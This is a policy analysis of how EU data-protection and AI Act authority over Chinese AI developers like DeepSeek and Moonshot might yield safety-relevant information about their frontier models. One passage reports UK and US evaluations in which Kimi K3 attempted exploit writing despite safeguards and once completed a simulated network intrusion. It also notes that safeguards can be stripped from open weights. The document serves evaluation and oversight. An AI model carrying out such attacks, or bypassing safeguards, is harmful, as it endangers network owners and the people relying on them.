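# EU jurisdiction over Chinese AI developers as a technical channel to their frontier models

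## Why European authority over Chinese developers might matter to AI safety

European Union law applies to AI companies that serve people in the EU, wherever those companies have their offices. A developer in Hangzhou that offers a chatbot to Italians can therefore receive binding questions from a European regulator, just as a developer in San Francisco can. (DeepSeek, the best-known developer in Hangzhou, has denied that this is so, and the rules on coverage take some care to apply.)

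American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general AI models available at a given time. European authority over Chinese developers therefore matters to AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. The company that trained a model holds much of what a safety official would want to know about it, including what the training data contained, which dangerous skills appeared in internal tests, and what the developer did about them. If European officials could get some of this information from both Chinese and American companies, they would know things that neither the US nor the Chinese government can easily learn about the other country's models.

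### The Chinese developers and how far behind they are

Five companies come up most often. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that it said matched OpenAI's best at a fraction of the cost. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost nearly $589 billion in market value in a single day on the news. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes Kimi. Z.ai, which many reports still call by its older name, Zhipu, makes the GLM series. MiniMax, another startup, and Z.ai together raised over $1 billion on the Hong Kong stock market in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

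The ranking of Chinese labs changes quickly. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes "a rotating cast of dozens" of strong Chinese labs competing with three leading American labs. This is awkward for a regulator, because an official who had spent 2025 building a working relationship with DeepSeek would have found the leading Chinese model at Moonshot by July 2026.

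The best Chinese models trail the best American ones, and in late 2026 they trail by more than they did in the summer. On the Intelligence Index, which the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in late November and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, had ranked third in the world in July. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer American models, as The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported. Some of the apparent decline is due to Artificial Analysis changing its method during the autumn and adding benchmarks on which Chinese models do slightly worse.

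Several groups have tried to convert test scores into a lag in months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses its own index of general capability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own tests of Chinese models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the lag in hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does Epoch's Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. They all use roughly the same method, which is to find the older American model that performs about as well and count the months between the two releases.

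| Source | What it compares with the leading models | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, general capability | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, many benchmarks | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, overall capability | June 2026 | About 6 months |
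| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber only | November 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The spread partly reflects the choice of task. On AISI's short hacking exercises, DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as an American model five months older. In AISI's simulated attack on a whole corporate network, it did worse than a model seven months older that was not the strongest of its time. Other measures are harder to interpret. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that DeepSeek scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. But DeepSeek came sixth with that score, so the benchmark barely separates the leaders and is little help in estimating how many months DeepSeek trails them.

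Half a year is a reasonable round figure for the gap over 2026 as a whole. Tom's Hardware expects it to grow to as much as nine months, because American officials have tightened the rules for Asian data centers that rent out advanced chips and American developers have strengthened their defenses against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). This journalist's projection deserves less weight than the test results, though an 18-point gap on the index is consistent with it.

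Being half a year behind does not make a model harmless. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated network attack on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. In one of ten attempts, however, it completed the whole attack, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits. (The simulated network had no active defenders, which makes it easier than a real one.)

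### Why Chinese developers release their weights

Most of these companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) explains the practice as a feedback loop in which free weights and low prices bring in users, who adapt and improve the models, and the improved models bring in more users. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models.

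The other reason is scarce computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. DW, the German broadcaster, describes Chinese firms responding to American chip controls with dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology. Releasing models openly probably helps because other people's computers do some of the work of serving users and trying out improvements.

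Releasing a model's weights does less for revenue than for usage. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to hundreds of models. In August 2026, seven of its ten most-used models were Chinese models with open weights, yet closed providers had taken 96% of the revenue there in mid-2025. The figures come from different years, but they suggest why a Chinese company might stop releasing the weights of its best models. Alibaba has already kept its large Qwen 4 model closed, offering it only through its own service.

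Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), so anyone with enough hardware can now study the model without asking Moonshot. Nobody can recall the weights, and AISI points out that users can then remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines where no one can monitor them. European legal authority over a developer is therefore most useful before a model's weights are released, and for models that stay closed, like Qwen 4.

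### The laws and who enforces them

Each EU member country has a data protection authority that enforces the GDPR, the EU's law on personal data. These authorities can demand information, order a company to stop processing data, and impose fines. Italy's authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, which OpenAI appealed, and banned DeepSeek's service in January 2025. Within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, authorities in Ireland, France, Greece and several other countries were also looking into the company. They ask what data it collects, from which sources, on what legal basis, and where it stores the data. Some of the answers bear on how a developer trained its model, but few would show whether the model can help someone break into a power station.

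The AI Act comes closer to that. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has enforced the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and serve as a base for many products. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the AI Office can request technical documents from a model's provider, test models, demand corrections and impose fines. The provider is the company that develops the model and puts it on the market under its own name. National authorities deal with most other AI systems.

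Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep certain documentation and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also address dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the best-known Chinese models of 2025 were probably below that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6 each used between 4.0 and 4.4 × 10^24. Its speculative estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which has a trillion parameters, is 1.5 × 10^25. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it may well be above the threshold too.

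Consumer law forbids companies from misleading customers, for instance about a product's reliability. National consumer authorities enforce it, which in Italy means the competition authority.

The Digital Services Act governs online platforms and other services that carry their users' content. The Commission supervises the largest ones, and national regulators supervise the rest. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Act over sexually explicit images linked to its AI tool Grok. Developers without a large platform are mostly affected indirectly, through other companies. For example, Berlin's data protection authority used a procedure in the Act to send Apple and Google notices about DeepSeek's app, which their app stores carried.

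### Europe as a broker

Europe has many regulators but few frontier models. AP calls the EU a "distant third" in AI behind the United States and China, and Epoch AI's figures through 2025 support this. Every model at the frontier since 2023 came from an American developer. Medium 3, released by the French company Mistral in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch's index, below the 139.3 that DeepSeek R1 had scored four months earlier.

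Some think Europe could act as a broker between the United States and China, helping them exchange information or reach agreements they would not reach alone. The EU has dual reach, meaning legal authority over both American and Chinese developers. The AI Office hired 38 more people in the summer of 2026 to monitor companies including OpenAI and DeepSeek. If it put the same questions to both, it could compare their answers on equal terms. It might also seem less partisan than the United States or China, because no European company is at the very front of AI development.

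The American and Chinese governments could benefit from a technical channel for information about frontier models. On September 8, 2026, three American agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through "malicious" distillation. Several leading Chinese labs reject such charges. Neither side has much reason to trust the other's claims about what its models can do or how it built them. It is much less clear whether Europe can provide that channel, since Chinese developers may not need the European market enough to answer its questions, and Europe itself wants to catch up in AI.

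### What would count as a technical channel

A technical channel carries real knowledge of a model from its developer to officials, and onward to others who need it. Five tests distinguish it from ordinary correspondence between regulators and companies, most of which would teach a safety researcher nothing.

1. It reaches people who know the model. A law firm, or the EU representative that a foreign company appoints to deal with regulators, can accept a letter and send back careful paragraphs. The engineers who trained the model know what went wrong along the way. The Commission can ask to interview a company's staff during an investigation, though it is another matter to get an engineer in Beijing to sit down for one.

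2. It carries information outsiders cannot already get. Open weights set this bar high. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro without going through either developer's own service, so a reply full of benchmark scores would add little. Training data is different: Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its data. Internal safety tests, unreleased models and rules for deciding what to release also stay inside the company. EconoTimes reported in December 2026 on a document attributed to DeepSeek that sets out three tiers for releasing models. A regulator with a working channel could ask whether the document is genuine and whether DeepSeek follows it.

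3. It lasts beyond one dispute. The Garante wrote to DeepSeek on January 28, 2025, DeepSeek answered the next day, and the ban came the day after that. An exchange like this leaves nobody to call when the next model appears, and the next model appears soon. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August.

4. What it yields may lawfully be passed on. Companies hand over trade secrets on the understanding that officials will protect them, and European law holds officials to that. A detailed account of a model's training could be valuable in Brussels and still never leave the building.

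5. Both governments accept Europe in the role. Quiet tolerance might be enough. Beijing would have to let its companies answer technical questions from foreign officials, and Washington would have to live with the same officials questioning American companies, at a time when, according to AP, European fines on American firms have already irritated President Trump.

A regulator can protect Europeans without Washington's approval or a lawful way to share what it learns, but it would need both, as well as Beijing's approval, to act as a broker between the US and China.

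## Deciding whether a Chinese developer is covered by EU law

Before putting a binding question to a Chinese developer, a European official has to establish that EU law covers the company. The GDPR covers a foreign company that handles the personal data of people in the EU while offering them a service. The AI Act covers a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Both laws will normally cover a Chinese developer with a chatbot open to Europeans, but usually only the AI Act will cover one that just publishes weights for download.

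### The GDPR test and the Italian case

Article 3(2)(a) of the GDPR covers a company with no office in the EU when it processes the personal data of people there in connection with offering them goods or services, even free ones. The company must intend to serve people in the EU. Under one of the law's recitals (the explanatory passages at its start), a website that Europeans can open is not enough to show this intention, but offering a European language or currency, or mentioning European customers, can be evidence of it.

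The best-documented test of this rule on a Chinese AI developer took three days. On January 28, 2025, the Garante wrote to the two companies that run DeepSeek's chatbot, one registered in Hangzhou and one in Beijing. The Garante's press release *IA* (2025) lists the questions. Besides the usual data protection questions, the Garante asked whether the companies kept personal data on servers in China and what kind of information they used to train the system. If they had scraped personal data from the web, they had to explain how they had informed the people concerned, including people who had never signed up for the chatbot. They had 20 days to answer.

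They took one. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order that banned the service, summarizes a reply of January 29 in which DeepSeek made three points. It had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to. It had removed its app from the Italian app stores. And the GDPR did not apply to its handling of personal data. (In the Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the press release announcing the ban, the reply arrives on January 30. The Garante called it "entirely unsatisfactory".)

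On January 30 the Garante checked. The app had indeed gone from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, and the QR code on DeepSeek's website no longer led to it. But the website still worked in Italy. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, and a notice on the site blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" for this, not any decision to leave Italy. People who already had accounts could log in as before. The Garante concluded that the companies "unquestionably" offered the service to people in Italy, so Article 3(2)(a) applied. It then found these breaches:

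- Article 31, the duty to cooperate with regulators, because the reply had not clarified the main points about DeepSeek's use of data.
- Articles 12 to 14, on informing users, because the privacy policy was incomplete and available only in English.
- Article 6, because the policy did not give a specific legal basis for each use of personal data.
- Chapter III, on individual rights, because users had too little information to exercise them.
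- Article 32, on security, because DeepSeek stored the data in China.
- Article 27, because DeepSeek had not appointed an EU representative.

The order barred both companies from processing the data of people in Italy, effective on receipt, and the Garante opened a fuller investigation. Disobeying the order could bring criminal penalties under Italian law as well as GDPR fines. Because the companies were based abroad, they had 60 days to appeal instead of 30.

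The Garante's order shows signs of haste. It dates DeepSeek's privacy policy to December 5, 2025, ten months after the order itself, whereas Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, gives the date as December 5, 2024. The reasoning on coverage is also thin, because the Garante discussed only whether Italians could use the service, not whether DeepSeek meant to serve them. Still, the facts supported coverage. DeepSeek could hardly have removed its app from the Italian stores unless it had been offering the app there. On February 14, two weeks after telling the Garante that the GDPR did not apply, DeepSeek added a section to its privacy policy for users in the European Economic Area. Christakis reports that every data protection authority that considered DeepSeek's denial rejected it.

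An authority can be right that the GDPR covers a developer and still enforce the wrong rule. Berlin's data protection authority accused DeepSeek of unlawfully transferring personal data to China. Christakis objects that no transfer takes place when a user in Berlin types directly into a service run from China, because no company in Europe holds the data first and sends it on. He relies on guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and one of the Board's examples is very close to DeepSeek's case. Even without a transfer, DeepSeek must have a legal basis for processing the data, inform its users and keep their data secure. The Garante's order avoids Christakis's objection because it treats storage in China as a security failing.

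EU data protection law gives a good basis for jurisdiction over a Chinese company that runs a chatbot, but a weak one over a company that only releases weights. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, which lets anyone run the model on their own machines. A hospital that does so sends nothing to DeepSeek, so the hospital, not DeepSeek, is responsible under the GDPR for what its staff type in. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked about scraping because the training data might still contain Europeans' personal data, but its order did not settle whether scraping alone would bring a developer under the GDPR.

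### How a model enters the EU market

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the details of the AI Act's test. They do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them.

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The leading Chinese models exceed this many times over. Placing such a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The guidelines cover most of the ways in which a Chinese model might reach Europeans:

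| How the model reaches Europeans | When it is placed on the EU market | Provider under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's chatbot, on a website or in an app store | When Europeans can first use it | The developer |
| A paid interface (API) or cloud service that other companies' software connects to | When it first becomes available in the EU | The developer |
| Weights on a public site such as Hugging Face | When the developer first uploads them for download in the EU | The developer, not the site |
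| A European company builds the model into its own product | When the European company first receives the model | The developer; the European company answers for the product |
| A company outside the EU builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU | When the product goes on sale in the EU | The developer, unless it clearly excluded the EU |
| Another company modifies the model heavily and releases the result in the EU | When the modified model first becomes available there | The company that modified it, for the modified model |

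A free upload of weights therefore counts as much as a paid service. DeepSeek's reply to the Garante would have been even weaker under the AI Act. The Act's test concerns the whole EU market, so leaving Italy would not have helped, and anyone in Europe could download R1's weights from Hugging Face.

The fourth row applies to Siemens. It is building Alibaba's Qwen into software that manages industrial products from design onward, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Under the guidelines, Alibaba is the provider of the model, and Siemens is responsible only for its own software.

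Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act can cover models they never release. The Commission also counts a model as placed on the market when a company uses it internally for a process that is essential to a service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that Alibaba ran behind a service it sold to Europeans could therefore fall under the Act, but one it used only for research would not.

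The Commission is already using its authority over Chinese developers. In late August 2026, it sent requests for information on safety and security to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It has not named the companies, and a request does not imply that a company broke the law.

### When another company becomes the provider

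A Chinese developer can stay outside the Act by excluding use of its model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If Z.ai licensed a model to a Singapore software company on the condition that nobody use it in the EU, and that company sold Europeans a product containing the model anyway, the European Commission would treat the Singapore company as the model's provider. Without that condition, Z.ai would be the provider from the day the product went on sale in the EU.

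This leaves a regulator worse off, because the Singapore company would owe documentation on a model it did not train and could hardly describe training data it had never seen. Excluding Europe also has a drawback for an open-weight developer, because a license that bars Europeans is no longer open. DeepSeek has not excluded Europe from R1, whose MIT license has no geographic limits.

Modified models are a more common case, since developers have built many derivatives of Qwen alone. In the Commission's view, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's abilities, generality or risk. As a rule of thumb, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications meet this test. Even when one does, the new provider has to document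 only its own changes. The original Chinese developer therefore remains the provider of nearly every version of its model that Europeans use, and it still has the knowledge that officials want.

### What open-weight developers are excused from

A developer covered by the AI Act may owe regulators little. The provider of an open model without systemic risk does not have to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. It still needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of its training content. The Commission justifies these two duties on the grounds that releasing weights reveals little about the training data.

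To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights along with information on its architecture and use, under a license that allows anyone to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Research-only licenses do not qualify, nor do licenses that require a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. The developer also cannot charge for the model, directly or indirectly. The Commission counts it as charging when a developer offers a model only on its own site and shows advertisements there, or when it requires personal data for access (except for security purposes).

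A developer can sell optional paid services and keep the open-source exemption. DeepSeek, for example, can sell access to R1 on its own servers, because anyone who prefers not to pay can download the same model. Alibaba cannot claim the exemption for Qwen 4, which is closed.

The exemption for open-weight developers removes much of what would make European authority useful for AI safety, because it excuses them from preparing technical documentation. A safety official would want this documentation, which covers training, testing and evaluation results. The exemption ends once a model carries systemic risk, so for a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, the most important question under the Act is whether its model carries that risk.

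### Older models and the August 2027 deadline

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the EU market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed many other parts of the Act but left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

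DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, and R1, released in January 2025, clearly qualify for the extra time. Later versions are harder to classify. The Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its life, starting with the large pre-training run (the main stage of training, on a huge amount of text), so further training by the same company does not create a new model. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, a few weeks after the cutoff, but made it by continuing to train V3. On a literal reading, V3.1 is the same model as V3 and also has until 2027.

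A developer could therefore gain time by improving an old model instead of training a new one. The advantage is temporary and probably small, since a company that wants to stay near the frontier eventually has to do a new pre-training run. A model from a new run that reaches Europe after August 2, 2025 gets no extra time. The GDPR has no equivalent grace period, which is one reason the Garante could act against DeepSeek in January 2025.

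### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. There is no agreed way to measure this, so the Act presumes it for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan how much computing they will use in advance, notice may be due before training starts.

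A developer can contest the presumption, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards have made the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, not as proof that none exists. It can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, which could suit Chinese developers well. Moonshot could point to how far Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the leading American model, though the Commission could reply that Kimi K3 ranked near the top only months earlier. The Act does not specify how far behind a model must be, and the Commission expects the standard to rise as models improve.

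The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of registered users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. In *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, a Commission spokesperson told the law firm Pinsent Masons that DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute, and that the AI Office could designate models based on capability. The firm thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider designating DeepSeek whether or not its compute passed the threshold.

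The Act has no 70-billion-parameter cutoff for the full systemic-risk duties, although Huxiu tells its Chinese readers that frontier Chinese models of at least that size have to meet them. A conventional model with 70 billion parameters would need about 24 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text to reach 10^25 operations.

### Working out the compute for DeepSeek-V3

Officials can estimate training compute themselves if a developer has published a few figures. The Commission's formula for large language models is

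compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is approximately the number of operations each parameter takes part in per token during training. About two occur when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects it.

The formula is meant for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a small part of the network. DeepSeek's technical report gives V3 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The active parameters are the ones that do the work, so they are the right number to use:

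6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

V3's training compute comes to about a third of the threshold. An official who used the model's total parameter count instead of its active parameter count would get about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly conclude that V3 was at six times the threshold.

The Commission's other method estimates computation from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chip for V3. With the peak speed and 50% utilization that the Commission assumes in an example with a very similar chip, that comes to about 5 × 10^24 operations. The 50% is a guess, and the H800 can run faster at the low numerical precision that DeepSeek used for much of the training, so the first estimate is more reliable. Both estimates are well under the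 threshold, even allowing for the 30% error that the Commission accepts in developers' estimates.

Any further training DeepSeek does on V3 adds to the model's total training compute, because the Commission treats the result as the same model. But to reach 10^25 FLOP through pre-training alone, V3 would have needed about 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on.

The estimate also helps companies that modify V3. A company that uses less than a third of the original 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.1 × 10^24, will normally not become a provider. Where a company cannot know or estimate the original compute, the Commission uses a much lower threshold for models without systemic risk, about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. By publishing its training figures, the developer of a model of this size lets customers use over 30 times more compute to modify it before they take on duties of their own.

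When a developer distills a stronger model, the compute used to train the stronger model does not count toward the EU's threshold. Compute used to generate private training data does count, but it adds little. For example, getting a trillion tokens of answers from a model with 100 billion active parameters, at about two operations per parameter per token, would add 2 × 10^23 operations, or 2% of the threshold. If the American accusations of distillation are right, some Chinese models gained part of their ability from training compute that the test excludes.

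### The newest Chinese models and the threshold review

Epoch AI estimates that the best-known Chinese models of 2025, probably with the exception of Qwen3-Max, were trained with less than half the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Models have grown since then, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. Whether it passes the threshold depends on how many of those parameters are active and how many tokens it was trained on. With the same share of active parameters as DeepSeek-V3 and the same number of tokens, its training compute would be about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 uses a smaller share, about 32 billion of its trillion parameters, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. With that share and token count, K3.1 Pro would come to about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the threshold.

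Both figures leave out the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Developers have been spending more on this stage, and it counts toward the total. Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore somewhat more likely to be above the threshold than below it. An official could determine the number of active parameters from the published weights, but only Moonshot knows for certain how much training it did.

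For closed models, the AI Office depends even more on what the developer tells it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model and fine the company, but it would first have to discover the failure.

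The threshold may change. The Commission must update it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and can do so through a delegated act, a type of secondary law, without reopening the Act. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed the threshold review among the priorities for 2026 but set aside work on the systemic-risk criteria. By April the Commission had still not committed to an update, even though tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

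Raising the threshold would probably release Chinese developers before American ones, because Chinese companies have less computing power to train with. Qwen3-Max would fall well below a threshold of 10^26, and so would Kimi K3.1 Pro on either of the estimates above. The Commission would then have to designate Chinese models one at a time to keep their open-weight developers under the documentation and safety rules.

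## Getting a developer with no European office to answer

A European official who has established that the law covers a company still needs someone there to reply. This is simple with OpenAI because the legal provider of its models is an Irish company with an address in Dublin, as OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) shows. DeepSeek had no European office when R1 came out. EU law requires such companies to appoint a representative in the EU. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, finds the same requirement in the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the rules on medical devices.

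### What an EU representative does

Article 27 of the GDPR requires a foreign company that serves people in the EU to appoint a representative, in writing, in one of the countries where those people live. Regulators and members of the public can then contact the representative as well as, or instead of, the company. The representative keeps a record of how the company processes personal data, and a data protection authority can order the representative to hand over information. The company remains liable for its own breaches. Public bodies are exempt, as are companies that process data only occasionally, make no large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and are unlikely to put anyone at risk. A popular chatbot processes data continuously, so its developer cannot use the exemption for occasional processing.

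Article 54 of the AI Act, which Springlex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces, asks more of the representative. A provider outside the EU must appoint one before placing a general-purpose model on the market. The representative then has to:

- check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties;
- keep a copy of that documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market;
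- give the AI Office, on a reasoned request, whatever it needs to judge compliance;
- cooperate with any action the AI Office takes on the model.

The provider's written mandate must give the representative the power to do all this, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024). Another law firm, Slaughter and May (2026), warns companies that the job involves more than receiving mail. A representative that believes the provider is breaking the Act must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. Such a resignation would be a valuable warning to officials who otherwise depend on the provider's own account. It may be rare, though, because the provider pays the representative and gives it most of its information.

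The open-source exemption covers the duty to appoint an EU representative as well as the duty to prepare technical documentation. For open models without systemic risk, officials therefore lose both the documents and the representative that would have kept them, though they can still write to the developer directly.

Even a conscientious representative is unlikely to have the developer's engineering knowledge. Prighter, an Austrian firm that represents several foreign technology companies, describes its work under the AI Act as keeping clients' documents ready for audit and handling communications with regulators. Prighter's *Authorised Representative for General Purpose AI Providers Under the EU AI Act* lists the Chinese developer MiniMax, the bill-splitting app Splitwise and a seller of mobile data plans for travelers among the firm's customers. A firm with such varied clients is unlikely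 to know why a team in Shanghai threw out a dataset.

Suppose the AI Office asked how a model's hacking skills changed during training. The representative could forward the question to the developer, press for a reply and pass it back. If the reply was vague, the Office would have to send a follow-up question by the same route, without ever speaking to the person who ran the tests. The arrangement works much better for existing documents, such as a safety report or a table of evaluation results, which the representative can hand over without understanding them.

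### The Greek ruling

The one European case that was mainly about a missing representative began on January 30, 2025, when Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights organization, asked the Hellenic Data Protection Authority (DPA) to investigate DeepSeek, noting the app's sudden popularity in Greece. On February 6, the DPA announced an investigation on its own initiative into whether the app complied with the GDPR.

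The authority issued Interim Ruling 18/2025 on May 21. It found that the GDPR covered the Hangzhou company and ordered the company to appoint an EU representative, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert's *Greece* (2025). On May 28, DeepSeek told the authority that it had appointed Prighter EU Rep GmbH, Prighter's Vienna company for EU representation. The authority closed the file the next day.

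By appointing a representative under Article 27, which makes sense only if the GDPR applies, DeepSeek in practice gave up its January argument to the Garante that the GDPR did not apply to it.

The Greek order was also very easy to obey. DeepSeek had to sign a contract with a firm in Vienna, but it did not have to reveal anything about its models or change how it ran them. The case is good evidence that a Chinese developer will comply with a small, specific demand from a European authority, but much weaker evidence of how it would respond to a demand for training records.

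Accounts differ on what the Greek authority closed. Digital Policy Alert says it closed the whole investigation of the app, while Christakis and Raj say it closed the part about the representative. If Digital Policy Alert is right, the authority opened an inquiry into the legality of a chatbot and ended it once it had a representative to contact. Neither account mentions any answer from DeepSeek about its data or training.

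### Inquiries in other European countries

Authorities in more than a dozen EU countries began looking into DeepSeek or received complaints about it within weeks of R1's release. The table follows the survey that Christakis and Raj published in January 2026, so it leaves out later events.

| Country | First public step, early 2025 | Public result by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Questions to DeepSeek, January 28 | Ban on processing Italians' data |
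| Ireland | Request for information, January 29 | None |
| France | Authority said it would question DeepSeek, January 30 | None reported |
| Belgium, Portugal, Spain | Complaints from consumer groups, January 29 to February 3 | None reported |
| Netherlands | Investigation announced by early February | Warning to users |
| Croatia | Request for information, reported February 3 | None reported |
| Luxembourg | Recommendations to the public, February 3 | Warning to users |
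| Greece | Investigation opened, February 6 | EU representative appointed |
| Poland | Analysis announced, February 7 | Warning to users |
| Lithuania | Advice to the public, February 11 | Warning to users |
| Germany | Joint investigation by several state authorities, February 14 | Berlin's notices to Apple and Google about the app |

Only the authorities in Italy, Greece and Germany took public measures aimed at DeepSeek. Several others instead warned their own citizens, which doesn't require a reply from China. Luxembourg's authority told people never to enter personal or confidential data in DeepSeek's online service. It added that, because DeepSeek had no representative in the EU, they would find it "difficult, if not impossible" to exercise their rights.

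DeepSeek may have answered letters from other authorities without the public knowing, since authorities often keep correspondence confidential during an investigation. When Andrews (2025) asked European authorities about DeepSeek that February for *How DPAs are trying to keep up with AI advances*, the Garante declined to discuss its inquiry. Of the ten authorities that replied, some were warning the public and others were watching for updates from fellow regulators. An official at Lithuania's authority told her that tracking every new AI product was not feasible. Limited staff is probably a large part of why so many inquiries produced no public result.

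Some authorities regularly ask technical questions. A legal specialist at Sweden's authority told Andrews that it usually looks into how a developer built its product, including the training methods and the flow of data. A safety official would ask similar questions, but the authority would be checking how the developer handles personal data, and it could not insist on answers about anything else.

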